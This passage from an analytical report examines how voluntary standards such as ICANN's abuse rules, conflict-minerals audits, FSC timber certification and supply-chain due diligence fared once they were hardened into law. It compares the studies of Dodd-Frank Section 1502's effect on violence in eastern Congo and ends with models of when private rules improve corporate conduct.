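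The objection is largely right, though ICANN has done more than coordinate. The 2024 duties impose real costs on registrars, and most companies voted for them. Companies that already spent money fighting abuse stood to gain from making their competitors do the same.

The companies also have considerable influence over how far the rules go. ICANN gets most of its income from fees that registries and registrars pay, and these companies form one of the two voting houses on the council that develops policy for generic domains. The current rules don't require a registrar that finds one malicious name to check the same customer's other names, according to ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025). A working group is drafting a rule that would require this check and aims to publish its first report by February 2027. ICANN's policies can't regulate domain prices, even though the 2025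 report describes attackers as highly sensitive to them.

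## What happened when voluntary standards became law?

ICANN could not impose duties on abuse until most registrars and registries had voted for them. A legislature doesn't need companies' approval, so it can bind those that would never have joined a voluntary regime. Turning a voluntary standard into a legal duty, often called hardening, should therefore fix the biggest weakness of private rules. Governments have tried it with conflict minerals, timber and, most ambitiously, human rights in supply chains.

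### From smelter audits to Section 1502

Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo have long taxed, stolen and traded four minerals that electronics companies need: gold and the "3Ts" (tin, tantalum and tungsten). Once a smelter has melted ore from several mines together, nobody can tell where the metal came from. The electronics industry therefore set up a programme, now run by the Responsible Minerals Initiative, that audits whether smelters buy only from conflict-free mines and publishes a list of the smelters that pass. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, added voluntary guidance on how companies should trace their minerals and respond to what they find.

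Both became part of legal compliance through Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Under the rule that the SEC adopted in 2012, a listed company that makes phones, for example, must first determine whether its phones need any of the four minerals. If so, it must make a reasonable inquiry into where the minerals came from. If they may have come from Congo or one of its nine neighbours, the company must investigate its supply chain using a recognised framework, such as the OECD's, and publish a report. The first reports were due in May 2014.

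The law doesn't prohibit anyone from buying conflict minerals. Companies can be liable for misleading reports, but in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) expect reputational risk to matter most. In 2014 an American appeals court weakened the rule by holding that the government couldn't force companies to say their products had "not been found" to be conflict-free.

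The European Union's conflict minerals regulation, which has applied since January 2021, places the duty on importers of ores and metals rather than on companies that sell finished products. It covers conflict areas worldwide, so it gives companies less reason to avoid Congo in particular. Most of the evidence on violence concerns the American law.

### The boycott

Buyers reacted long before the SEC wrote its rule. In September 2010 Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces for six months. Before the ban ended, two industry coalitions, whose members included Apple, Dell and HP, announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals didn't fund conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying there.

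Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, explain why it was easier for companies to leave Congo. Documenting a whole supply chain was expensive and uncertain, and Congo supplied only a tiny fraction of the world's tin, tungsten and gold. Its share of tantalum was larger, at about 15%, but companies had other sources for that too.

Official exports of the 3Ts fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could explain some of the drop, but mining itself probably declined too, because satellite images show that forest clearing slowed around 3T mines but not around gold mines. Chinese companies that the law didn't cover kept buying, at a large discount. Up to 16% of Congo's population depends on small-scale mining, and a 2016 study by Parker and others found that the boycott increased infant mortality (cited in Nagamori and Nishimura, 2025, *The Impact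 of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports*).

Gap's threat to withdraw its orders had improved failing factories, whose managers could fix problems such as a blocked fire exit before the next audit. The same threat worked badly in Congo because most miners couldn't respond to it. They couldn't certify their own mines, and in 2011 very few mines had a certified route to market. Buyers were in effect penalising miners for where they worked, whether or not an armed group controlled the mine.

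When certified trade did grow, it went through few buyers. Nagamori and Nishimura show that China was a major importer of Congolese tin before the SEC adopted its rule in August 2012. Afterwards, nearly all recorded exports went to Malaysia, whose smelters had the necessary certification. They estimate that demand stopped responding to price, which suggests that Congolese exporters depended on these smelters.

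The trade data clearly show the change of destination, but the estimates of how demand responded are weak. The estimate for the period before the rule uses 17 monthly observations and implies that a 1% increase in price would have cut demand by about 27%, which is hard to believe. In April 2017 the SEC suspended enforcement, yet the tin kept going to Malaysia. China returned as a major buyer only after May 2019, when the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Nagamori and Nishimura attribute the return to Chinese manufacturers stocking up on tin, which is plausible, but the timing of one event is weak evidence.

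### Did the law reduce violence?

The first rigorous estimate, by Parker and Vadheim (2017), suggested that the law had backfired. Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more years of data and more than three times as many mines. Bloem (2023) compared Congo and its neighbours with countries the law did not cover and also found more conflict. Baik and colleagues then reported a large decline in conflict. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues dispute that finding in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (2026), using data up to 2022.

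| Study | Years covered | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | Eastern Congolese territories inside and outside the zone the policy targeted | Looting at least 143% more likely, and more battles in territories with gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | The same, with 2,282 mines instead of 659 | With an average number of gold mines: battles up 44%, looting up 51%, violence against civilians up 28% |
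| Bloem | Before 2016 | Congo and its neighbours against countries the law didn't cover | More conflict |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | Mining and other regions, in countries the law did and didn't cover | About 35% fewer conflicts in mining regions, relative to other regions |
| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | Eastern Congolese territories inside and outside the targeted zone | With an average number of gold mines: violence 69% more likely. No measurable effect for the 3Ts |

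The most important difference between the studies is the date from which they measure the law's effect. Baik and colleagues measure it from the first company reports, in 2014, and compare the following years with 2010 to 2014. They argue that companies needed time to trace their suppliers, and that most couldn't determine the origin of their minerals in the first year. The other studies compare the years after July 2010 with the years before.

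A hypothetical territory has 10 attacks a year before the law, 20 a year during the boycott and 13 a year once certified trade resumes. A study that began in 2010 would find that attacks fell by 35%, while one that began in 2004 would find that they rose by 30%. Both would be correct, but only the second would show whether Congo was better off with the law than without it. Rockmore and colleagues make essentially this objection to the 2024 study. They argue that Baik and colleagues have no true "before" period, because the boycott and Kabila's ban had already changed behaviour by 2011. The 2024 study's own graphs show violence in the targeted territories diverging from the rest after July 2010, with no visible jump in 2014.

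Baik and colleagues also chose a different comparison area. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and used a triple difference, which takes the change in conflict in the mining regions of Congo and its neighbours, subtracts the change in those countries' non-mining regions, and then subtracts the same gap for countries outside the law. This removes trends that affected African mining regions generally. But the map of mines for this test showed large industrial sites and made it hard to separate the four minerals from others. Armed groups in eastern Congo mostly prey on small-scale mines, so the 35% figure partly reflects places where the law had less to change.

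Studies of small-scale mines in eastern Congo disagree less than their headlines suggest. Baik and colleagues found that conflict fell after 2014 in territories with many 3T mines, with weak evidence of an increase where gold was common. Rockmore and colleagues also found more violence around gold. They found no measurable effect for the 3Ts, which could mean that nothing happened or that an early increase and a later fall cancelled out.

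Armed groups have an obvious reason to turn to gold, since a fighter can carry a valuable amount in a pocket and refiners can hardly ever trace it. The 3Ts are bulky and leave the mine mixed with waste rock. Parker and Vadheim also offer an explanation for the looting. An armed group that lives off one mine has a reason to keep the miners working and tax them steadily. When the boycott made that mine worthless, the group gained more by robbing villagers or fighting a rival for a gold site. The Kimberley Process apparently caused no such shift in its first decade, but buyers then were not abandoning a whole region's minerals at once.

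The finding on gold isn't certain either. The policy targeted territories where armed groups were already active, so violence there could have increased for other reasons. Rockmore and colleagues report that experts attribute part of the increase from 2017 to shifting alliances and to the growth of the Allied Democratic Forces, a group that often attacks civilians. Violence also became easier to count, because a single new monitoring project supplied 38% of recorded events in 2018, up from 6% the year before. The gold result holds when they leave out that project's reports, and also when they stop the analysis in 2016. The separate finding that battles became 102% more likely does not hold when they allow each territory its own long-term trend.

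The law therefore probably increased violence around gold mines, and there is no good evidence that it made eastern Congo more peaceful than it was before 2010. It is still unclear whether the certification system has reduced violence around 3T mines since the boycott. Even a perfect system might have had a limited effect, since armed groups also make money from charcoal, cannabis, palm oil and extortion, and Stoop and colleagues cite an estimate that only 8% of the conflicts are over natural resources.

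### What companies did with the reporting duty

Companies changed their buying, even if peace didn't follow. Baik and colleagues found that the share of certified smelters in companies' reports rose gradually after 2014, and that more companies bought from a smelter once it was certified. The shift was larger when more people had downloaded a company's reports from the SEC's website, which fits the idea that public attention makes disclosure laws effective.

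But many of the reports contained little information. In 2014, only 224 of the 1,328 companies that filed one included a list of their smelters. By 2018, 512 of 1,119 did, still less than half. The rising share of certified smelters is calculated only from companies that chose to publish enough detail, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The law also requires an independent audit only when a company describes a product as conflict-free, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to avoid making that claim.

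### Timber: why a certificate isn't enough

Austria had to withdraw its 1992 restrictions on tropical timber because they discriminated against imports. Later timber laws avoid that problem by applying the same test to domestic and foreign wood. One is the US Lacey Act, a 1900 wildlife law that Congress extended to timber and other plants in 2008. It prohibits trade in wood harvested in violation of the source country's laws. Importers must declare the species and the country of harvest, and penalties are heavier for companies that knew or should have known the wood was illegal. In 2015 the flooring retailer Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty to offences involving oak from the Russian Far East and agreed to pay more than $13 million.

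The EU Timber Regulation, which has applied since March 2013, also prohibits illegal timber but prescribes how a company must check for it. An importer that buys tables from a factory in Vietnam, for example, must record the species, quantity, country of harvest and supplier, and obtain documents showing that the logging was legal. It must then assess the risk that the documents are false. If the risk is more than negligible, the importer must either reduce it, for instance by asking for more documents or sending a sample to a laboratory, or not sell the tables.

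An FSC certificate counts as evidence in that assessment. If the certificate is valid and the documents are consistent, the importer may reasonably conclude that the risk is negligible. But if the invoice names a species that doesn't grow in the stated country, having a certificate is no excuse for ignoring the discrepancy. The importer is responsible in both cases.

This can seem wasteful to a company that has already paid for certified wood, but the certificate doesn't establish that the timber is legal. It describes whether a forest or a firm met the scheme's standard when the auditor last visited. It can also be wrong, as shown by the certified companies that authorities had fined or convicted. Credit ratings are the best warning against giving certificates more legal weight, because they became more tempting to inflate once regulations relied on them. If an FSC or PEFC label settled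 whether timber was legal, importers would have reasons to look for the most lenient certifier. AI statutes that build on companies' own safety frameworks raise the same question of how much legal weight to give a private standard.

Trade figures suggest that the American law deterred some imports. In 2015 the economist Jeffrey Prestemon found that, after the 2008 amendment, imports of hardwood lumber and plywood from countries with a lot of suspected illegal logging fell and their prices rose, as expected if the law had made illegal wood riskier to sell. This is a reasonable test of how American buyers responded, but not of how much logging the law prevented, because the wood might have been sold in countries without such a law.

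National authorities enforced the European regulation unevenly, and it was hard to prove that a shipment broke the forestry laws of a distant country. The law's design also left a gap, since it allowed wood from any forest that the local government had permitted someone to clear.

### A deforestation law that keeps moving

The EU adopted its Deforestation Regulation in 2023 to close that gap. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya as well as wood, so it applies to farming that forest certification didn't include. Companies may not sell a covered product in the EU if it comes from land deforested after 31 December 2020, even if the clearing was legal. The supplier's documents must include the coordinates of the land, which officials can compare with satellite images. Private certificates can again inform the risk assessment but can't replace it.

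The penalties are also much clearer than those for breaking a private code. According to Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation regulation officially postponed again* (2025), they may include fines of at least 4% of a company's EU turnover, confiscation of the goods or revenue, and a temporary ban on dealing in the products.

As of early December 2026, nobody has had to pay a fine under the EU deforestation regulation, because it doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to larger companies from 30 December 2024, but the EU postponed it by a year that month and by another year at the end of 2025. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported at the end of October that the rules were due to take force on 30 December 2026. Many of the smallest businesses have until 30 June 2027, according to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*.

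The EU has also eased the law's requirements. Large traders further down the supply chain no longer have to file their own due diligence statements, though they must register and keep records of their suppliers and customers for five years. In July 2026 the Commission adopted a measure that removes leather, hides and some rubber products from the law, and adds soluble coffee and certain palm oil derivatives from 30 December 2027. It then sent the measure to the European Parliament and the Council for scrutiny, as reported in EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026).

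The Commission said its changes would make the law clearer and more predictable for businesses, but dropping leather from it is harder to defend on environmental grounds. Fern's *European Commission reduces scope of products under EU Deforestation Regulation* points out that most deforestation for cattle occurs in Brazil, and that Italy is the second-largest buyer of Brazilian hides by volume. Fern is a forest campaign group, and its figures don't show how much deforestation the leather trade causes, since ranchers earn most of their money from beef. Still, the change would allow imports of hides from cattle raised on recently cleared land, but not of beef from the same animals.

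### Due diligence for whole supply chains

Timber and minerals laws each cover a few products, but due diligence laws require large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental harm throughout their business. Due diligence laws draw on the United Nations' voluntary guiding principles on business and human rights, which ask companies to identify harms, prevent them and account for what they did.

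France made this compulsory in 2017, after the Rana Plaza collapse had shown how little French retailers knew about their suppliers. The law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish a "vigilance plan" and carry it out. Anyone with a legal interest can ask a court to enforce this duty, and victims can claim damages if a breach caused their harm. Parliament had included fines of up to €30 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the obligations were too vague to punish.

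Germany relied on a regulator instead. Its supply chain act has covered companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany since 2023, and those with at least 1,000 since 2024. A federal agency can demand changes and fine the largest companies up to 2% of their worldwide turnover. The act creates no new right for victims to sue for damages.

French courts have used their powers mostly to make companies improve their documents. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal company, to produce a more precise assessment of its risks and better procedures for checking subcontractors, after a union sued. The court declined to order specific measures to protect workers. Earlier that year, another Paris judge dismissed a case against TotalEnergies over the East African oil pipeline that had divided banks and NGOs under the Equator Principles. The dismissal was on procedural grounds,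 so the NGOs never got a ruling on whether the company's plan was good enough.

Companies were slow to meet even the duty to publish. In 2021 the French NGOs Sherpa and CCFD-Terre Solidaire found no plan from 44 of the 263 companies they believed the law covered. That publication rate is high compared with voluntary regimes, but a published plan doesn't show that a factory changed. Measuring the effect on factories would be difficult because each law applied to all the largest companies at once, leaving few similar companies for comparison. Researchers could compare the suppliers of companies just above the 5,000-employee threshold with those of companies just below it, much as Amengual and Distelhorst did with audit scores at Gap.

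### The European directive before and after the omnibus

In 2024 the EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which would have imposed similar duties on companies in every member state. The EU began to cut the directive back before any company had to comply. A "stop-the-clock" law in 2025 delayed it by a year. A broader package called Omnibus I, which entered into force on 18 March 2026, then rewrote it.

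| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | All from July 2029 |
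| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Liability to victims | Common EU rules | National rules |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Dropped |

The change to liability matters most for victims. Under the amending directive, published on EUR-Lex, governments must still make sure victims receive full compensation when a company is liable for harm caused by a failure of due diligence, but each country decides when a company is liable. Countries no longer have to let unions and NGOs sue on victims' behalf. They also no longer have to apply their own liability rules when the harm happened abroad. European courts usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, so an injured factory worker in Bangladesh could sue a German brand in Germany and find that Bangladeshi law decides the case.

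Omnibus I also narrows what companies have to look for. A company starts with a broad survey of where harm is most likely, using information it can reasonably obtain, which usually means without questioning its suppliers. It then investigates the areas where the likely harm is worst. If it follows these steps and still misses an abuse, it faces no penalty under the directive. This approach saves small suppliers from answering dozens of questionnaires, many of which probably achieved little, but it is poor at finding problems that nobody has reported yet. A brand relying on public information might well have known in early 2013 that Bangladeshi factories were dangerous, but not that its own orders were being sewn in Rana Plaza.

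Supporters of the cuts had a serious argument. *The future of European competitiveness*, a report cited in the directive, called the due diligence rules a major source of regulatory burden. According to the directive, the largest companies also have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on checks. The European Coalition for Corporate Justice (2026), which represents NGOs, called the result "watered down" and blamed "relentless corporate lobbying". The large firms still covered can pass some of their standards on to suppliers, so the number of companies removed from the law overstates the loss of protection. But a company with 3,000 employees and a risky supply chain now has no duty under the directive.

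The amended directive could even weaken earlier national laws. It limits how far governments can go beyond its core requirements and lets them narrow the scope of existing laws to match it. Germany's act applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees, but the government could exempt all those with fewer than 5,000. In September 2025 the German cabinet had already approved a bill to abolish the act's reporting duty and limit fines to serious breaches.

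### What legal force is worth

These laws reach companies that campaigners would struggle to influence. Section 1502, for example, required a report from any listed manufacturer that needed the four minerals, including makers of components that most consumers have never heard of. Law can also give outsiders a way to enforce a promise. A union was able to sue La Poste without having a contract with the company, whereas villagers near a badly run dam can't enforce the Equator Principles against a bank.

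Equal conditions for competitors have been harder to achieve. Chinese buyers could purchase Congolese ore cheaply because American companies had left. Repeated delays have a similar effect within Europe. A chocolate maker that mapped its cocoa farms in time for the December 2024 deadline has carried that cost for two years, while its slower competitors saved the money. Companies that expect the next deadline to move too have good reason to wait.

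Lawmakers seem to have learned from the boycott in Congo. Under the amended directive, a company that has failed to stop a severe abuse at an essential supplier may suspend the relationship only as a last resort, and must keep working with the supplier towards a solution where possible. This is closer to the Bangladesh Accord, which obliged brands to help pay for repairs before they could end the relationship. A government could further reduce the risk of boycotts by helping mines or farms get certified before buyers face any penalty.

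After a political reversal, companies sometimes keep the compliance systems they have built. More than 1,100 companies still filed conflict minerals reports in 2018, the year after the SEC suspended enforcement, and Congolese tin continued to move through the certified Malaysian route. The smelters already had their certificates and the buyers had their procedures, so dropping them would have saved little. Companies have not formed such habits around the European due diligence directive, because the EU rewrote it three years before any company has to comply.

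## Under what conditions do private rules improve conduct?

Most private regimes can't fine companies, so they have to make compliance worthwhile. Whether they succeed depends on what a company gains by complying, what compliance costs, and what is likely to happen if it cheats.

### A simple compliance condition

Suppose a company has joined a regime and is deciding whether to follow its rules. It will comply if:

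gain from membership + (chance of detection × penalty) ≥ cost of compliance

In an invented example, complying with a rule gains a company $2 million a year and costs it $5 million, and the penalty for being caught cheating is $10 million a year. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the gain plus the expected penalty is $2 million + (0.2 × $10 million) = $4 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so the company cheats. If better audits raise the chance to 0.4, the total is $2 million + (0.4 × $10 million) = $6 million, and the company complies.

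The gain must depend on complying, as with lower fuel bills or extra orders for factories that pass audits. If the company could keep the whole gain while cheating, it would compare only the expected penalty with the cost of complying. Even with the better audits, the expected penalty is 4 and the cost is 5, so it would still cheat. Symbolic adoption is attractive because a logo may impress customers whether or not the company has changed anything.

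A member of a voluntary regime can also leave. Complying brings in 2 and costs 5, so the company will stay and comply only if membership is worth at least 3 in other ways, such as access to buyers who insist on the label. If that access is worth only 2.5, the company cheats under the weak audits and leaves under the better ones. Stricter checking then shrinks the regime without improving anyone's conduct.

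Gap changed the penalty for breaking its labour code. Failing factories already got help, but they improved much more once they could lose their orders. The Gujarat experiment mainly improved detection, by making auditors report pollution more honestly.

The condition assumes that companies weigh the consequences of breaking the rules and are able to follow them. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, describes two other reasons for breaking the rules. A firm may not share the norm behind them, or it may lack the skills or information to follow them. Small suppliers that join because a customer insists are especially likely to lack the skills or information, and a bigger penalty won't provide either. For example, Congolese miners couldn't certify their own mines, however much trade they stood to lose.

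### Standards as clubs

Potoski and Prakash compare a voluntary standard to a club to explain what companies gain from membership. A standard can keep non-members from using its name, much as a golf club can keep them off the course. One member's use of the name doesn't use it up for the others. Most of the cost of membership comes from meeting the standard rather than from fees.

This creates a trade-off for whoever runs the club. A strict standard earns a better reputation, but fewer companies can afford to meet it. A lenient one attracts more members, which makes the label better known, but if every company has the label, it doesn't show which ones perform best. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, add the problem of free riding, in which companies outside the club benefit from the cleaner environment that its members pay for. Some programmes try to avoid the trade-off by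 offering several levels, such as the silver, gold and platinum ratings of the LEED label for green buildings.

A club also needs outside audits, published information and penalties, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords". Without them, members can cheat while still benefiting from the club's reputation, which eventually loses its value. The sponsor must also persuade people that it won't change the rules unfairly. Customers may worry that an industry association will quietly weaken a standard once people trust it, and companies may worry that it will tighten the standard after they have spent money to meet it.

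Club theory explains some of the precedents well. Producers who found the FSC too strict could join its more flexible rival, PEFC, and Responsible Care had almost no monitoring or enforcement in the years when its members failed to cut pollution faster than other firms. The theory explains the behaviour of outsiders less well. It predicts that they will reward members for good conduct, but certified timber seldom sells for more. And if outsiders can't tell a strict club from a lenient one, as investors couldn't with AAA mortgage securities, a sponsor has little reason to choose the strict one.

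### Powerful buyers with brands to protect

Mayer and Gereffi expect private rules to work best when a large buyer has power over its suppliers, the buyer has a valuable brand, campaigners can organise against it, and the reform suits its commercial interests. They illustrate these hypotheses with examples but do not test them.

The evidence on buyers' power is mixed. Gap's threats worked better on suppliers that faced more competition. But Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues (2015), in *Production goes global, compliance stays local*, found that power in the supply chain was not the key predictor of compliance among suppliers to Hewlett-Packard (HP). They analysed 484 audits of 261 factories from 2005 to early 2009, and visited 45 factories to check the audit reports.

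A vulnerable brand seems to better explain why a company writes a code than whether its suppliers obey it. Mayer and Gereffi point out that the grain traders ADM and Cargill have enormous power over suppliers but face little public pressure, because few consumers know their names. HP had a famous brand and wrote its code before any scandal forced it to. Yet only 30% of the factories it had audited more than once met its rules on working hours at the latest audit.

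Of the four factors, public pressure has the best evidence behind it. Wages rose at Indonesian factories that campaigners targeted, and companies in Chile cleared forest more slowly after a campaign against Chilean wood. But campaigns depend on how much an issue moves people, which may have little to do with how much harm it does. The deaths of dolphins in tuna nets led to a successful label partly because people like dolphins, while private rules have done much less for fish.

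The HP audits also support the idea that cheap reforms are easier to get. These are the shares of factories that fully complied with some of the items:

| Item | First audit | Latest audit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on hazardous product content | 50% | 84% |
| Dormitories and canteens | 37% | 61% |
| Guards on machines | 66% | 79% |
| Working hours | 22% | 30% (not statistically significant) |
| Wages and benefits | 57% | 57% |

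Distelhorst and colleagues had no comparison group of unaudited factories, so they can't show that HP's programme caused the improvements. But the difference between the items is what we would expect if factories fix a machine guard more readily than they raise pay.

These factors aren't all necessary. Registrars transfer disputed domain names on ICANN's instructions, although hardly any consumers have heard of ICANN or would join a boycott over a domain name. ICANN has enough power over registrars to make them comply without the other factors, at least when complying is only a small burden.

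### Domestic law and a free press

Bartley puts more weight on the laws and politics of the country where a factory or forest is located. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that states, companies and NGOs regulate best together, because each can do things the others can't. For instance, a brand can cancel an order, an NGO can publicise an abuse, and a government can prosecute it.

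Toffel, Short and Ouellet (2014), in *Codes in Context*, provide the largest test of these ideas. They used more than 44,000 audits of 21,836 supplier factories in 47 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. An average audit found 6.4 violations. The study estimated how that number changed when a country scored one standard deviation higher on various measures, holding its income and the factory's industry constant:

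| Measure | Change in violations per audit |
|---|---|
| Press freedom | −1.71 |
| Legal protection of collective labour rights | −0.41 |
| Number of international labour treaties ratified | −0.28 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| International NGOs per person | No significant change |

A free press had by far the strongest association, equal to about 27% of the average. Toffel and colleagues think this is because journalists can expose abuses and local activists can publicise what they find. NGOs may still help despite the lack of a clear result, since they may choose to work where conditions are worst.

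Violations were also about 16% less common when the buyer came from a country whose citizens cared more about the environment and consumer causes. This result is less convincing because American companies commissioned 81% of the audits and German companies most of the rest, so it could reflect any other difference between American and German buyers.

Every factory in the study was subject to a code, so the results can show where compliance is higher but not whether codes cause it. They also leave most of the variation in compliance unexplained. The variance in violations within countries was about twelve times the variance between them. Some of the variance within countries is probably noise in the audits, but a buyer can evidently find both good and bad factories in the same country.

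Distelhorst and colleagues found that national context predicted compliance among HP's suppliers better than repeated audits or help from the buyer did. Factories in China complied much less than those in countries with stronger regulators and civil society. The share of Mexican suppliers that met the standard for industrial hygiene rose from 44% to 100%, while in China it fell from 28% to 25%. But many countries had too few factories to study separately, so the researchers sorted countries into three groups, which also differed in economic development. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of regulators and civil society.

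*Complements or Substitutes?* (Locke, Rissing and Pal, 2013) compared HP suppliers across countries and found better compliance where the government enforced its laws more actively. The fieldwork suggests that factories had more reason to fix the problems HP's auditors found if a government inspector could also punish them. In terms of the compliance condition, a working state adds a second chance of detection and a second penalty. Where the state was weak, independent organisations concerned with workers could sometimes work with employers and brands to raise standards.

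Private rules that defer to local law may also share its weaknesses. HP's code protected the right to form a union only "in accordance with local laws". 95% of factories complied at their latest audits, but a Chinese factory could pass without allowing an independent union.

The evidence broadly supports Bartley's claim, though domestic law can't explain everything. He found that private rules did better in forestry than in labour within both Indonesia and China. According to Quack, Bartley attributes this partly to how mobile and visible production is, and to how much influence groups outside the industry have over a scheme. A company can move a clothing order to another country, for example, but not a forest. Quack thinks Bartley relies too much on the assumption that binding rules and penalties are the best way to get compliance, when companies and regulators may first need help to build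 the necessary skills.

### The six precedents compared

Credit ratings fit awkwardly here, because the question is whether the agencies judged honestly. "Compliance" in that row means giving an accurate rating.

| Regime | Cost of compliance | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Penalty | Ease of exit | Backing by law | Best evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Stewardship Council | High if the owner wants to clear forest, low if it is already well run | Approved auditors | Forest owner | Loss of certificate | Easy, and a rival label exists | Some: certificates count as evidence under EU timber law | Less clearing in Chile, more large mammals in Gabon and Congo |
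| Labour codes | Low for basic safety, high for pay and hours | Brand's staff or auditing firms | Brand or factory | Loss of orders, seldom used | Hard for a dependent factory, easy for a brand | Usually little, but the Bangladesh Accord is a binding contract | Better audit scores after Gap threatened orders |
| Kimberley Process | Low for most traders, high for governments that can't control mining | Governments, with peer review | Mostly governments | Exclusion from almost all legal trade | Hard for a producing country | Strong: each member's own law | Fewer battles near river diamonds |
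| Equator Principles | Varies by project, mostly borne by the borrower | Banks and independent consultants | Bank or borrower | Default on the loan, if the bank insists | Easy for a bank, hard for a borrower in mid-loan | Courts enforce the loan contracts | More environmental conditions in loans |
| Credit ratings | Fees lost when issuers choose a kinder agency | Investors, by comparing ratings with defaults | Nobody pays for a routine check; issuers pay the agencies | Lost reputation, and later lawsuits | Hard for issuers to do without ratings, easy to switch agency | Very strong before 2010, weaker since | Fairly reliable bond ratings, disastrous mortgage ratings |
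| ICANN | Low for transferring a name, higher for refusing criminals' business | ICANN's staff, or expert panels in disputes | Mostly the regulated companies, through fees | Loss of the contract | Almost impossible without leaving the business | Contract law, with American government oversight until 2016 | Faster action against malicious names |

Where conduct improved, the party that had to change usually stood to lose something important and couldn't easily go elsewhere. Gap's suppliers could lose a major customer, and a diamond exporter could lose nearly every legal buyer. They were also able to make the required change, and someone could observe whether they had. Chile is a partial exception because its timber companies could choose another label. But campaigners were watching them, and the companies that chose the FSC had helped write its Chilean standard.

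Conduct improved least where breaking the rule was profitable and hard to detect, as with union rights and unpaid overtime, or where auditors depended on the companies they audited for business. Sometimes the rule didn't cover the harm. For example, when Zimbabwe's army killed miners, the diamonds from those fields didn't count as "conflict diamonds", because the term covered only diamonds that funded rebel groups.

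Legal backing helped the Kimberley Process but probably made credit ratings worse. In the Kimberley Process, the law punishes people who evade the check. With credit ratings, the law rewarded high ratings without ensuring they were accurate, which increased demand for generous ones. It is therefore useful to ask which behaviour a law rewards as well as how much force it adds.

Six cases can't prove any of this. The table has seven features, and even if each were a simple yes or no, there would be 128 combinations. Six regimes can cover at most six of them, so several explanations will fit equally well. The regimes are also famous and long-lived, so the list leaves out codes that collapsed early. The last column compares different things, such as battles, audit scores and loan contracts. The experiments and comparisons within single regimes are better evidence about causes than the pattern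 across the six.

### Does self-regulation hold off the law?

The threat of law can make companies join a private regime, as it did with Responsible Care after Bhopal. But once companies have joined, people may see less need for a law, which weakens the threat.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models self-regulation as a contest between companies and consumers. Consumers want a law against pollution, but organising a campaign for it is expensive. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that a law is no longer worth the effort.

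A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how both sides can gain. A strict law would be worth 10 to consumers, and the campaign to win it would cost them 4. If companies do nothing, consumers campaign and end up with 6. Now suppose companies voluntarily make changes worth 7 to consumers. A law would then add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so consumers don't campaign and end up with 7 instead of 6. The companies avoid both the stricter law and the cost of fighting it. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once we count the money that both sides would have spent on politics.

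The result depends on companies keeping their promises. If consumers expect a clean-up worth 7 but get one worth 3, they have given up a campaign that would have left them with 6. The compliance condition matters here because a promise that prevents a law also removes one of the penalties for breaking the promise.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their toxic emissions when membership of conservation groups grew, and they treat that growth as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. The finding is reasonable evidence that pressure works, but growing membership might also mean that customers and neighbours had become less tolerant of pollution. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a separate model in which the possibility of self-regulation leads to delay, a drawback even when self-regulation saves administrative costs.

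Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used survey experiments on activists, ordinary Americans and government officials to test whether voluntary programmes reduce support for laws. They first asked whether people supported a strict law, such as a ban on plastic food containers. Then they described a voluntary programme and asked again. The programme included either all companies or half of them, and its requirements were either demanding (70% recycled plastic, for example) or modest (30%). Respondents considered up to three of six issues, including tuna fishing and fuel efficiency.

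The article's supplement, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), gives results for 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group. When every company took part, a deep programme cut their support for the law by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and a shallow one cut it by 13 to 16. When only half the companies took part, support fell by 3 points at most, even if the programme was deep. Results were similar among 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition.

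The small effect of the half-industry programme may be partly due to the study's design. Many respondents saw it just after a programme that included every company, which would have made it look worse. When people in the Audubon group saw the half-industry programme first, support fell by 6 to 8 points, still much less than the 17 to 19 points for the programme that included every company.

Malhotra (2019) reports that in simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies did nothing. That share fell to 16% when every company joined a shallow programme and to 4% when every company joined a deep one. So an industry can get most of the political benefit from a shallow programme if every company joins. This is a problem for club theory, which relies on outsiders to reward strict standards.

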